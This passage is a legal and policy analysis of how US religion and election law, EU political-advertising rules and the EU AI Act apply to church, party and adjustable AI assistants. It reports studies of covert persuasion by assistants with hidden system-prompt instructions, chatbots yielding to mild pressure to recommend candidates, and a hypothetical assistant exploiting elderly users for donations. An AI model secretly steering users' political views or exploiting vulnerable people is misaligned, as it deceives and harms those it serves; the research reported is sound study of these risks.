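Parents can also object to an assistant with no religious label. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court held that parents in Maryland were likely entitled to keep their children out of lessons with LGBTQ-themed storybooks that conflicted with their religion. If a school set the adjustable assistant to teach a particular view of marriage, parents who rejected that view could seek a similar opt-out, but they would need to show a real threat to their children's religious upbringing. The New Republic reports that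 Colorado has quoted *Mahmoud* in the preschool case to support the principle that neutral, general policies may burden religion incidentally.

Prisons and hospitals have more freedom to offer religious assistants, because the people in them often cannot go to a church or mosque. Governments have long paid chaplains for that reason. In state prisons that receive federal money, a statute from 2000 protects inmates' religious exercise with a test like RFRA's. A prison that put the church assistant on inmates' tablets but blocked a Muslim equivalent would therefore need a compelling reason. It also could not make parole depend on using the church assistant. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for a Wisconsin inmate whose prison had pressured him to attend a drug program built around belief in God.

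The same distinction applies to the veterans' hospital with Lutheran chaplains. Chaplains may use the church assistant, and patients may ask for it. If the hospital made the assistant the only way to request pain relief from bed, a patient would have a strong claim under the Establishment Clause and RFRA.

### Article 9 in Europe

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may never interfere with belief itself. They may restrict its practice, including teaching, only if the restriction passes much the same tests, such as proportionality, that Article 10 sets for limits on speech. A European court must therefore assess whether even a neutral, general law is proportionate, whereas an American court applying *Smith* might end its review once it found the law neutral.

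A vendor has a weaker religious freedom claim in Europe than under *Hobby Lobby*. In 1979 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the court, decided that a profit-making company could not rely on the right to religious freedom in Article 9. Churches and a company's owners as individuals can rely on it, but the vendor itself would do better to argue freedom of expression.

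European judges share much of the American reluctance to judge doctrine. Greece convicted Ibrahim Serif, whom some Muslims in Thrace had chosen as their mufti, of usurping the functions of a minister of a "known religion". In *Serif v. Greece* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction violated Article 9 because the state had no good reason to punish a man for leading a group that willingly followed him. A law that punished a community for treating an AI assistant as a spiritual guide would face the same objection, provided nobody was deceived.

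In *Lautsi v. Italy* (2011), the court let Italy keep crucifixes in public classrooms, partly because it considered a crucifix on a wall an essentially passive symbol. But in *Folgerø v. Norway* (2007), it ruled for humanist parents whose children could get only partial exemptions from a religion course weighted towards Christianity. A church's AI assistant that pupils had to use would be much closer to the Norwegian course than to a crucifix, because it would answer their questions.

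### The church assistant in a parish and in a public school

Suppose a parish in Arizona puts the church assistant on its website with the notice "Only Pastor Meyer can read your messages." A parishioner types a confession about an affair, and the assistant replies that God has forgiven it. The parishioner later learns that the vendor's staff have read the conversation, and the divorce lawyer for the parishioner's spouse demands the log.

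The parishioner can't sue over the assurance of forgiveness, because a court would have to decide whether it was sound doctrine. The broken promise about who could read the messages is an ordinary factual claim, and the parish may be as liable as the vendor if it wrote the notice without checking. The parish might argue that confidentiality is a matter of doctrine. Church Law & Tax's *First Amendment Religion Clauses Prohibit Court from Resolving Confidential Communications Claim* describes a court that refused for that reason to hear a claim over a priest's disclosure of a confession. But the parishioner's claim is different because it depends on a sentence on a website rather than on the sacrament of confession. The clergy privilege probably wouldn't protect the log of the messages unless a court accepted that the parishioner was really writing to the pastor.

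If a public school in the same town licensed the church assistant as its only homework helper, a Muslim pupil who asked about the Reformation would get a Lutheran account of it and an invitation to pray. The school would have made religious instruction part of compulsory education. An opt-out would not necessarily make the program lawful, since *Mahmoud* gives parents a right to have their children excused from lessons but does not authorize a school to preach to the other pupils.

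The school could lawfully have a history class compare the church assistant's answers with those of a Catholic assistant and a secular one, because public schools may teach about religion. If it lets student clubs use its classrooms after hours, it must let a Lutheran club meet there on the same terms, and the club may bring the assistant.

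## Election law and political advice from assistants

Judges avoid ruling on religious doctrine, but governments regulate election campaigns in detail. How their rules apply to an assistant depends on what kind of answer it gives:

1. Voting information: "Polls in Ohio close at 7:30 p.m."
2. Voting advice: "Given what you've told me about rent and schools, Lopez suits you best."
3. Advocacy: "Vote for Lopez, who will bring down your rent."
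4. Paid political advertising: the same sentence, shown to the voter because the Lopez campaign paid for it.

American law is fairly lenient about honest mistakes in voting information. Many states punish people who spread falsehoods about when or how to vote, but generally only if they do so intentionally. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey over 2016 posts telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A federal appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that Mackey knowingly joined a conspiracy. Meta's Llama 2 made much the same false claim about California in a test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, and there is no sign that anyone at Meta intended it.

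### Errors about how to vote

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. McQue's figures came from a study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, in which researchers asked seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, common questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Some of those errors were harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

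On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In Spanish, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface. The researchers had compared answers from that interface and the public website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Meta pointed to its total spending on safety and security. SpaceX, which now owns Grok, did not respond.

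Error rates vary greatly with the questions and the grading. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Gardner gives a rate of 5.1% for clear factual errors across all the questions in the other study. To learn how often its assistant misinforms voters, a vendor would have to test it on the rules of the places where people use it.

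### Advice on whom to vote for

For decades, websites known as voting advice applications have matched voters with parties by comparing voters' answers to a policy questionnaire with those of the candidates. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss site Smartvote showing that small changes in the questions or in the measure of similarity can substantially change the recommendation. Still, such a site normally gives the same result for the same answers, and outsiders can check its method, whereas a chatbot may give different results for the same answers, and outsiders may be unable to check how it reached them.

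In October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with the country's established voting advice sites. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat the opinions of invented voters who closely matched particular parties. The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Some other parties, including the Christian Democrats, hardly ever came first, even for voters who shared their positions. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

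The chatbots pulled left-wing voters towards one large party and right-wing voters towards another, so a test that only measured the chatbots' average lean to the left or right could have missed the problem.

American chatbots usually decline to pick candidates, though not very firmly. NPR tested five of them on New York races while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, sometimes just a remark that the user was "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent.

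OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September included a request for a voting recommendation. Both replies are reasonable, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a week would still get 10,000 such requests.

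Some users also find the advice helpful. David Rand of Cornell University, who studies AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum to an AI assistant and asked which candidates best matched his values, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Friends who knew local politics better endorsed his picks, but Rand warns that AI tends to mirror a user's own biases. No general US federal law forbids an independent company from answering such a question.

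### Whether slanted assistants change votes

The best-known experiments measure how people respond to an assistant that is trying to persuade them. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, two months before the 2024 election. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the shift among likely Trump voters was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

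About a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so the effects did not depend on hiding the AI's slant.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Science*, examined what makes an assistant persuasive. The researchers recruited 76,977 people in Britain to discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up on one model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

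Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point to their persuasive effect. Telling the model to supply many facts worked much better but made the facts less accurate. In the most persuasive setups, 29.7% of factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Small developers can use these methods too, since extra training for persuasion made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions.

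In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to divide a city budget after talking to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them that it might be biased. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points. The researchers measured these changes immediately afterwards, so the study does not show whether they lasted.

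All these participants had been asked to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general assistant, which 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary assistant. A third group also used an ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

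The hidden instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects translate to 1 and 21 percentage points in votes on a $1,500 monthly payment, and the 1-point effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Even people who did see the arguments moved much less than those in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is a weak form of persuasion. Users also rated the slanted assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

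This is the best available evidence on a vendor secretly changing a system prompt, though it covers only one fairly obscure issue. A determined company could fine-tune its model for persuasion or have it bring up politics more often, but it would run a greater risk of discovery. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

Conversations with a party's assistant would resemble the persuasive ones in the experiments, but voters have to open it first. In the American experiment, the largest effects were on people who opposed the candidate being promoted, and they seem the least likely to seek out the party's assistant.

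### Warnings and California's bot law

A warning can help people resist persuasion. In Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking to a persuasive model, and others in one of the studies also learned about the model's specific motives. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less able to correct economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased, so warnings can also make people resist accurate information.

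Fisher and colleagues found that participants who noticed the bias were influenced just as much as those who did not. But the researchers did not randomize who noticed it, so experiments that randomly assigned warnings are better evidence of what a label would do.

Most disclosure laws require only that people be told they are talking to software. A voter who sees just that notice does not learn that a political party wrote the assistant's instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment that compared an "AI-generated" label with a notice about the chatbot's persuasive intent, and found that disclosing the intent reduced persuasion.

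California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication and influence a vote or a sale. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot calls itself "Dana, a volunteer from Fresno" and accurately describes the candidate's tax plan. The chatbot has deceived voters about what Dana is, but the campaign could argue that it has not deceived them about the content of its messages. The California law covers public websites and apps, so it may not reach ordinary text messages, which campaigns reportedly use for two-way conversations between AI and voters. The party assistant can comply by introducing itself as AI. The law does not require it to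 disclose its slant, although the party's name will normally reveal it.

### Express advocacy and corporate money

US federal campaign finance law mostly regulates money. Under this law, express advocacy means openly urging people to elect or defeat an identified candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court gave examples such as "vote for", "elect" and "defeat". The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the law, also counts messages that a reasonable person could only understand as urging a candidate's election or defeat. "Lopez has the better housing plan" is probably not express advocacy, but adding "so vote on Tuesday to put her in Congress" makes it express advocacy.

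Since *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a corporation may spend as much as it likes on express advocacy if it acts independently of candidates. It must report spending above fairly low thresholds. A vendor could therefore lawfully instruct its assistant to urge all its American users to vote for a particular candidate. Users might leave, however, and consumer law would still apply if the vendor advertised the product as neutral.

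A corporation may not contribute to a federal candidate. A contribution includes "anything of value" given to influence a federal election, so a free service counts as well as cash. The FEC values the contribution at the usual and normal charge minus what the campaign paid.

### A vendor that gives a campaign free accounts

Suppose an incorporated vendor normally charges $30 a month for each account on its assistant. It gives the Lopez campaign 40 free accounts for the six months between the primary and the general election for Congress:

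40 accounts × $30 × 6 months = $7,200

The entire $7,200 is an illegal contribution, because a corporation's limit is zero. If the vendor's owner had paid for the accounts from personal funds, the limit for individuals would apply. In the 2025–26 election cycle, that limit is $3,500 per candidate for each election, with primaries and general elections counted separately. The owner would still be $3,700 over the limit.

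Discounts work similarly. Suppose every customer who buys 40 accounts pays $24 a month for each. The campaign can pay that normal price too. If it pays only $10, the vendor has given it $14 per account each month, or $3,360 over six months. That is below the individual limit but still illegal for a corporation. A free trial is generally fine if the vendor offers it to all new business customers on the same terms.

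A campaign that later discovers a contribution was illegal has 30 days to refund it, which here would mean paying the vendor what the accounts were worth. If the contribution had been legal, the campaign would have had to report it.

Some vendors face additional rules. Companies with federal contracts may not contribute even to super PACs, the political committees that can otherwise take unlimited corporate money for independent spending. Foreign companies may not contribute to candidates at any level. State law determines whether American companies may contribute in state and local races, and some states allow it.

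The FEC has sometimes allowed free services that a company offers to both parties for business reasons. In 2018 it let Microsoft give political customers extra account security at no additional charge, because the company would offer it on a nonpartisan basis and wanted to protect its reputation. A vendor that offered every campaign free protection against hacking could use that precedent. Relying on it for a free speechwriting assistant would be riskier, because the assistant would help a campaign win votes much more directly.

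### Coordination and the press exemption

A company's spending is no longer independent if the company coordinates it with a candidate. The FEC's test for communications considers whether someone other than the campaign paid, whether the content falls into certain categories, and whether the payer and the campaign dealt with each other in certain ways. A campaign's request for the message is enough to meet the third part.

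Lopez's manager could ask the vendor to have its assistant mention her jobs plan whenever users ask about unemployment. If the vendor agreed, it might be making an illegal corporate contribution, but the outcome is uncertain. The FEC's content categories mostly cover "public communications", which online include only messages placed for a fee on someone else's website, app, device or advertising platform. An answer in the vendor's own app may not qualify. In 2024 the FEC let a Texas political committee coordinate door-to-door canvassing with candidates for a similar reason. The vendor would compare its assistant to a canvasser, and an opponent would reply that a corporation had given the campaign a valuable service. The opponent seems to have the better reading of the ban on corporate contributions.

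The press exemption excludes news stories, commentary and editorials from the limits. A newspaper can endorse Lopez and print thousands of copies of the endorsement without making a contribution. The FEC has applied the exemption to online publications but, with narrow exceptions, not to outlets that a party or candidate owns or controls, so the party can't rely on it for its assistant. A newspaper has a decent claim to the exemption for a chatbot that answers from the paper's own editorials. The vendor of a general assistant has a weaker claim, because it does not usually operate as a press organization and nobody edits the assistant's answers before they appear.

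### What the FEC has not decided

The FEC does not appear to have ruled on whether a chatbot's unprompted recommendation is an expenditure by its vendor, or on whether a general assistant qualifies for the press exemption. It also has not explained how to value an answer. If one answer costs the vendor a fifth of a cent, 500,000 answers urging users to vote for a candidate cost $1,000, not counting the far larger cost of training the model.

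Two older disputes suggest that the FEC would be reluctant to treat slant alone as a contribution. Republicans complained that Twitter had helped Joe Biden in 2020 by restricting links to a *New York Post* story about his son, and that Gmail's spam filter caught more Republican than Democratic fundraising emails. The FEC dismissed both complaints after the companies gave commercial reasons for their actions. It would probably do the same for an assistant that leans left because of its training data. A complaint would be harder to dismiss if there were an internal message saying "help Lopez win" and the company had been in contact with her campaign.

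In September 2024 the FEC also declined to write special rules for AI in campaign advertising. It said the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever technology a campaign uses. It lost its quorum in spring 2025 and cannot issue advisory opinions without at least four members.

### Political advertising in the European Union

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which took effect in October 2025, covers more than paid advertisements. It includes messages by or for a political actor, such as a party or candidate, unless they are purely private or commercial, and messages from anyone else that are likely and designed to influence an election. In both cases, the message must normally be provided for payment, through in-house activities or as part of a political advertising campaign.

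Political advertisements must carry a label naming the sponsor and a link to details such as the amount paid. Online targeting based on personal data requires the person's explicit consent, and advertisers may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinion. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply.

The regulation does not address assistants that recommend candidates. It mentions AI mainly in its rules on targeting, which require advertisers to disclose whether they used it. Its general definition of political advertising could still cover the party assistant, because a party produces its messages to win votes. Many of the duties fall on companies that prepare or publish political advertising as a service, so they apply more clearly to a contractor that runs the assistant for the party than to a party that builds one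 for its own website.

An adjustable assistant that answers "which party suits me?" is probably outside the regulation if no political actor pays for or directs the answer. A mistaken recommendation may influence a vote, but nobody designed it to do so. If a party paid the vendor to appear first, the answer would be a political advertisement and would need a label. (The EU AI Act has a separate category for systems intended to influence voting.)

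### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Brazil regulates assistants much more directly. In 2024, its Superior Electoral Court, which runs elections and writes rules for them, allowed campaigns to use chatbots to communicate with voters if they disclose the use of AI. The chatbots may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

For the October 2026 elections, the court added a rule that AI providers' systems may not recommend candidates to voters, even when a voter asks. In NPR's test, four chatbots produced a list of candidates for a user "in a hurry", which would have been a legal problem in Brazil.

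The rule protects voters from advice like that in the Dutch test, but it also blocks good advice. An assistant could not answer Rand's question about the school board forum, although it could still summarize what each candidate said. An American version of the rule would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

Brazil lets campaigns use labeled chatbots but bans recommendations by assistants, and it is less clear how these two rules fit together for the party assistant. A campaign chatbot would be of little use if it could not ask for votes, so the sensible reading is that the ban applies to general assistants that voters might mistake for impartial advisers. A party would want the court to confirm this before relying on it.

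### Developers' own campaign rules

A party can also violate the terms of the company whose model it uses. In January 2024, a super PAC supporting Dean Phillips, who was running against President Biden in the Democratic primaries, launched Dean.Bot to answer voters' questions in Phillips's voice. The start-up Delphi had built it on OpenAI's technology. The bot carried a notice that it was AI. OpenAI still suspended Delphi's account, without any court or agency being involved, because its rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent.

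OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 still prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. This is in slight tension with its *Model Spec*, which lets a vendor instruct a model to argue against affirmative action. OpenAI seems to allow arguing about an issue but prohibits campaigning for a candidate, and a political party's assistant would do both in the same conversation.

Anthropic once had a similarly broad ban and relaxed it in September 2025. According to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request but prohibits deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence political discourse, and misleading information about voting. It tested these rules with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. These scores show that the models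 could distinguish the two kinds of request, but they don't measure the accuracy of the models' voting information. To direct American users to reliable voting information, Anthropic planned to show them a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service.

Voluntary rules are hard for outsiders to enforce. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a small 2024 test in which Claude and ChatGPT did not link to the voting sites that their makers had promised to use. A developer can also change its policy in the middle of a campaign. A party that wants more certainty can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, though it should check the license.

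### The party assistant and the adjustable assistant

An American party that wants to offer the party assistant should pay the vendor's normal price and report the expense. FEC rules require a party committee's public website to carry a notice of who paid for it. The party should put the same notice in the chat window, since it is unclear whether one on the home page is enough. The assistant may praise the party's candidates and criticize their opponents as much as the party likes. The party should be most careful with voting information. Linking to the election office would be safer than letting the model state a registration deadline, because a wrong date could keep the party's own supporters from voting.

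The vendor of an adjustable assistant must decide how the assistant responds when a user selects "conservative" and asks whom to vote for. If the assistant compares the candidates' positions with the chosen standpoint and offers the same service to socialists, the vendor has a good argument that it is selling a product rather than supporting a candidate. In the EU, the answer would probably not count as political advertising. In Brazil, the assistant could explain conservative policies but could not name a candidate to vote for.

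Hall suggests in Free Systems that companies could ask political groups to help write the standpoints their assistants offer, so that a "conservative" answer is not a caricature. This would probably make the answers more faithful, but it creates a campaign finance risk if the group is a party or a campaign. The FEC can treat paying to redistribute a campaign's own materials as a contribution, which a corporation may not make. The company could reduce the risk by working with think tanks instead, or by inviting all parties on the same published terms and keeping candidates' names out of the instructions.

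## What EU AI and data protection law requires

A party that complies with European election law must also check its assistant against the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence in force since August 2024. The Act works much like product safety law. It bans a few practices, imposes strict duties on a list of risky uses, requires companies to tell users some basic facts, and leaves most other systems alone. It does not require an assistant to be politically or religiously balanced. An assistant's duties depend mostly on its purpose, so two products with the same slant can face very different rules.

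### Providers, deployers and fine-tuning

Most duties under the AI Act fall on the "provider", which develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether or not it charges. The model developer is the provider of the underlying model, and the vendor is usually the provider of the assistant built on it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes, so a parish using an assistant in its work is a deployer, but a family using one privately is not. A political party that hires a contractor to build an assistant and puts its own name on it is both provider and deployer. The Act also binds a Texas vendor that sells to parishes in Bavaria.

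Fine-tuning a model rarely makes a vendor its provider also. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the vendor cannot find out how much power the original training used, and the original is not among the most powerful models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

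Suppose the vendor of the church assistant fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens (fragments of words) of Lutheran texts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is about 70,000 times below the threshold, so the vendor is the provider of the assistant but not of the model.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another organization takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Changing the purpose takes no technical skill. A party official who writes "persuade users to vote for us" into a general assistant's system prompt can make the party the provider of a high-risk system. Fine-tuning an assistant on the catechism for months would not have this effect.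 Nor does a parish become a provider under this rule just by renaming the church assistant "Ask St. Anne's", because the assistant is not high-risk.

The original provider must normally give the new provider the information it needs. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning might count as such a specification. A party that ignored the ban could then have to write its technical documentation without OpenAI's help.

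### Manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 contains the Act's outright bans. To prove illegal manipulation, a regulator must show four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, whether or not anybody intended that effect.
3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made, or the system's objective is to bring this about.
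4. The result is significant harm to somebody, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The party assistant normally doesn't meet the first test, because open argument is neither subliminal nor deceptive. A general assistant with secret instructions to favor one party might meet it, but a regulator would struggle to show that it meets the others. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden instructions barely moved users' opinions, which makes an appreciable impairment hard to prove. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, describe significant harm mainly as damage to health or finances. If an assistant deliberately told a party's opponents the wrong polling day, they would lose their votes without suffering either kind of damage. To count this as significant harm, a regulator would have to argue that the recitals only give examples, which their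 wording allows.

The second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator does not have to prove that the system used a deceptive technique, but it must show that the system materially distorts behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The list of vulnerabilities does not include religious belief, though a recital gives religious minorities as an example of people whose social situation may expose them to exploitation.

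Suppose the church assistant's system prompt tells it to look for lonely users over 75 and warn them that God will abandon them unless they donate. An 80-year-old widow then gives away most of her savings. The vendor has exploited her age, the warning changed what she did with her money, and her loss is significant. An assistant that only teaches that Christians should give to the poor would not violate either ban.

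Article 5 also forbids systems that infer a person's religion or political opinions from biometric data. An assistant therefore may not use a voice recording to guess that a user is Muslim and adjust its answers. The ban does not cover guesses based on typed questions, but data protection law still applies to them.

### Assistants meant to influence votes

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Point 8(b) of Annex III puts a system in this category if its intended use is to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes systems whose output does not reach people directly, such as software for organizing a campaign.

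The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the provider's purpose decisive, including any purpose it advertises, whether or not the system actually changes votes. Influencing turnout counts as well as influencing the choice of party. The rule covers local, national and European votes, regardless of who deploys the system.

Two of the Commission's examples closely fit political assistants. One is a chatbot that tries to persuade voters, on behalf of political actors, to support a candidate or policy. The other is a voting advice application that uses AI. A traditional voting advice website with a fixed questionnaire and fixed scoring may not be an AI system. The Act could therefore apply strict rules to chatbots like those in the Dutch voting-advice test but not to the established sites they were compared with.

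Tools that schedule rallies, predict donations or draft slogans for party staff to review are outside the category, as is an election authority's neutral chatbot about polling hours. The Act also exempts some systems within the category that perform only a minor task. The Commission's example is software that checks the tone of campaign texts people have already written. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, and persuading voters is hardly a minor task anyway. None of the Commission's examples under point 8(b) involves religion.

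High-risk systems remain legal, and the European Commission describes political influencing as a legitimate activity. The provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve a suitable level of accuracy. It must also assess its own compliance before launch and register the system in an EU database. Kuenzler and Schmid explain that the Act requires checks for bias in training data only where the bias is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. These checks would not cover a preference for the party's own tax policy, but the party would have to test whether its assistant invents policies or gives voters the wrong registration deadline.

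### What vendors must tell users

Article 50 requires providers to design assistants to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. An animated priest like Father Justin would need one if users could mistake him for a real priest on a video call.

The provider must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. A party that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This disclosure rule probably does not apply to answers in a private chat, but it could apply if the party posted them as articles on its website.

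Article 50 does not require disclosure of an assistant's standpoint, who wrote its system prompt or who paid for it. Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to name their sponsor, which might give voters more information if that regulation covers the assistant. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on July 20, 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began.

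### Duties for the underlying model

Developers of general-purpose models must document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. A vendor that sells an assistant to churches can use the information to learn the model's limits, but the developer has no express duty to report how the model leans on abortion or taxes.

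The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks it creates across the EU, and report serious incidents. The recitals mention negative effects on democratic processes among these risks. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which requires every signatory to examine four risks, including "harmful manipulation". This category covers models that could distort beliefs or behavior on a large scale, so a mild lean to the left would not ordinarily qualify.

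Computing power is a poor guide to persuasiveness, however, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model about as persuasive as a far larger one. A party could produce such a model while staying far below the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to know about the model.

According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the rules for AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces them. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) notes that recent amendments expanded the office's powers. It now supervises many assistants whose vendor developed the underlying model, while national authorities generally supervise small vendors that use another company's model.

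### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Those amendments came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. The EU postponed the high-risk duties largely because the technical standards for meeting them were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
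| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Article 50 and most other rules; enforcement against model developers |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child abuse images; machine-readable marking for systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including elections |
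| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The high-risk duties start in December 2027, so they will not apply to party assistants during France's presidential election campaign, with the vote due in spring 2027. Assistants already on the market before December 2027 will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Parties that want to prepare early have little guidance. Only one of the standards had been published by October 2026, and it covers how organizations manage quality rather than how to test a chatbot.

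### Classifying the four assistants

The party assistant will be high-risk from December 2027, because its purpose is to win votes and voters read its answers directly. Point 8(b) covers influence on people "in the exercise of their vote", which the European Commission reads as requiring a link to an election or referendum. The party could object that the assistant only explains its programme. That argument might work for an assistant that helps party members study policy and goes offline during campaigns, but it is weak for one the party promotes to voters, since a party normally explains its programme to voters in order to be elected.

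The church assistant is not high-risk, so it needs only the notice and marking required by Article 50. The Commission excludes systems that are only incidentally capable of influence, and this covers an assistant that keeps teaching that abortion is wrong during a referendum like Ireland's in 2018. The case for calling it high-risk is strongest during such a vote on a moral question, because its teaching may well affect some votes. If the bishops had the vendor add "urge users to vote No" to the system prompt, the assistant would have an electoral purpose and become high-risk.

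Adjustable assistants are the hardest to classify. The European Commission's draft would leave out general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that refuses to give voting advice or offers only neutral facts about elections. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the advocacy group European Partnership for Democracy reads the draft as treating a general chatbot that lacks such safeguards and freely answers election questions like a dedicated voting advice tool. It asks the Commission to state this rule explicitly.

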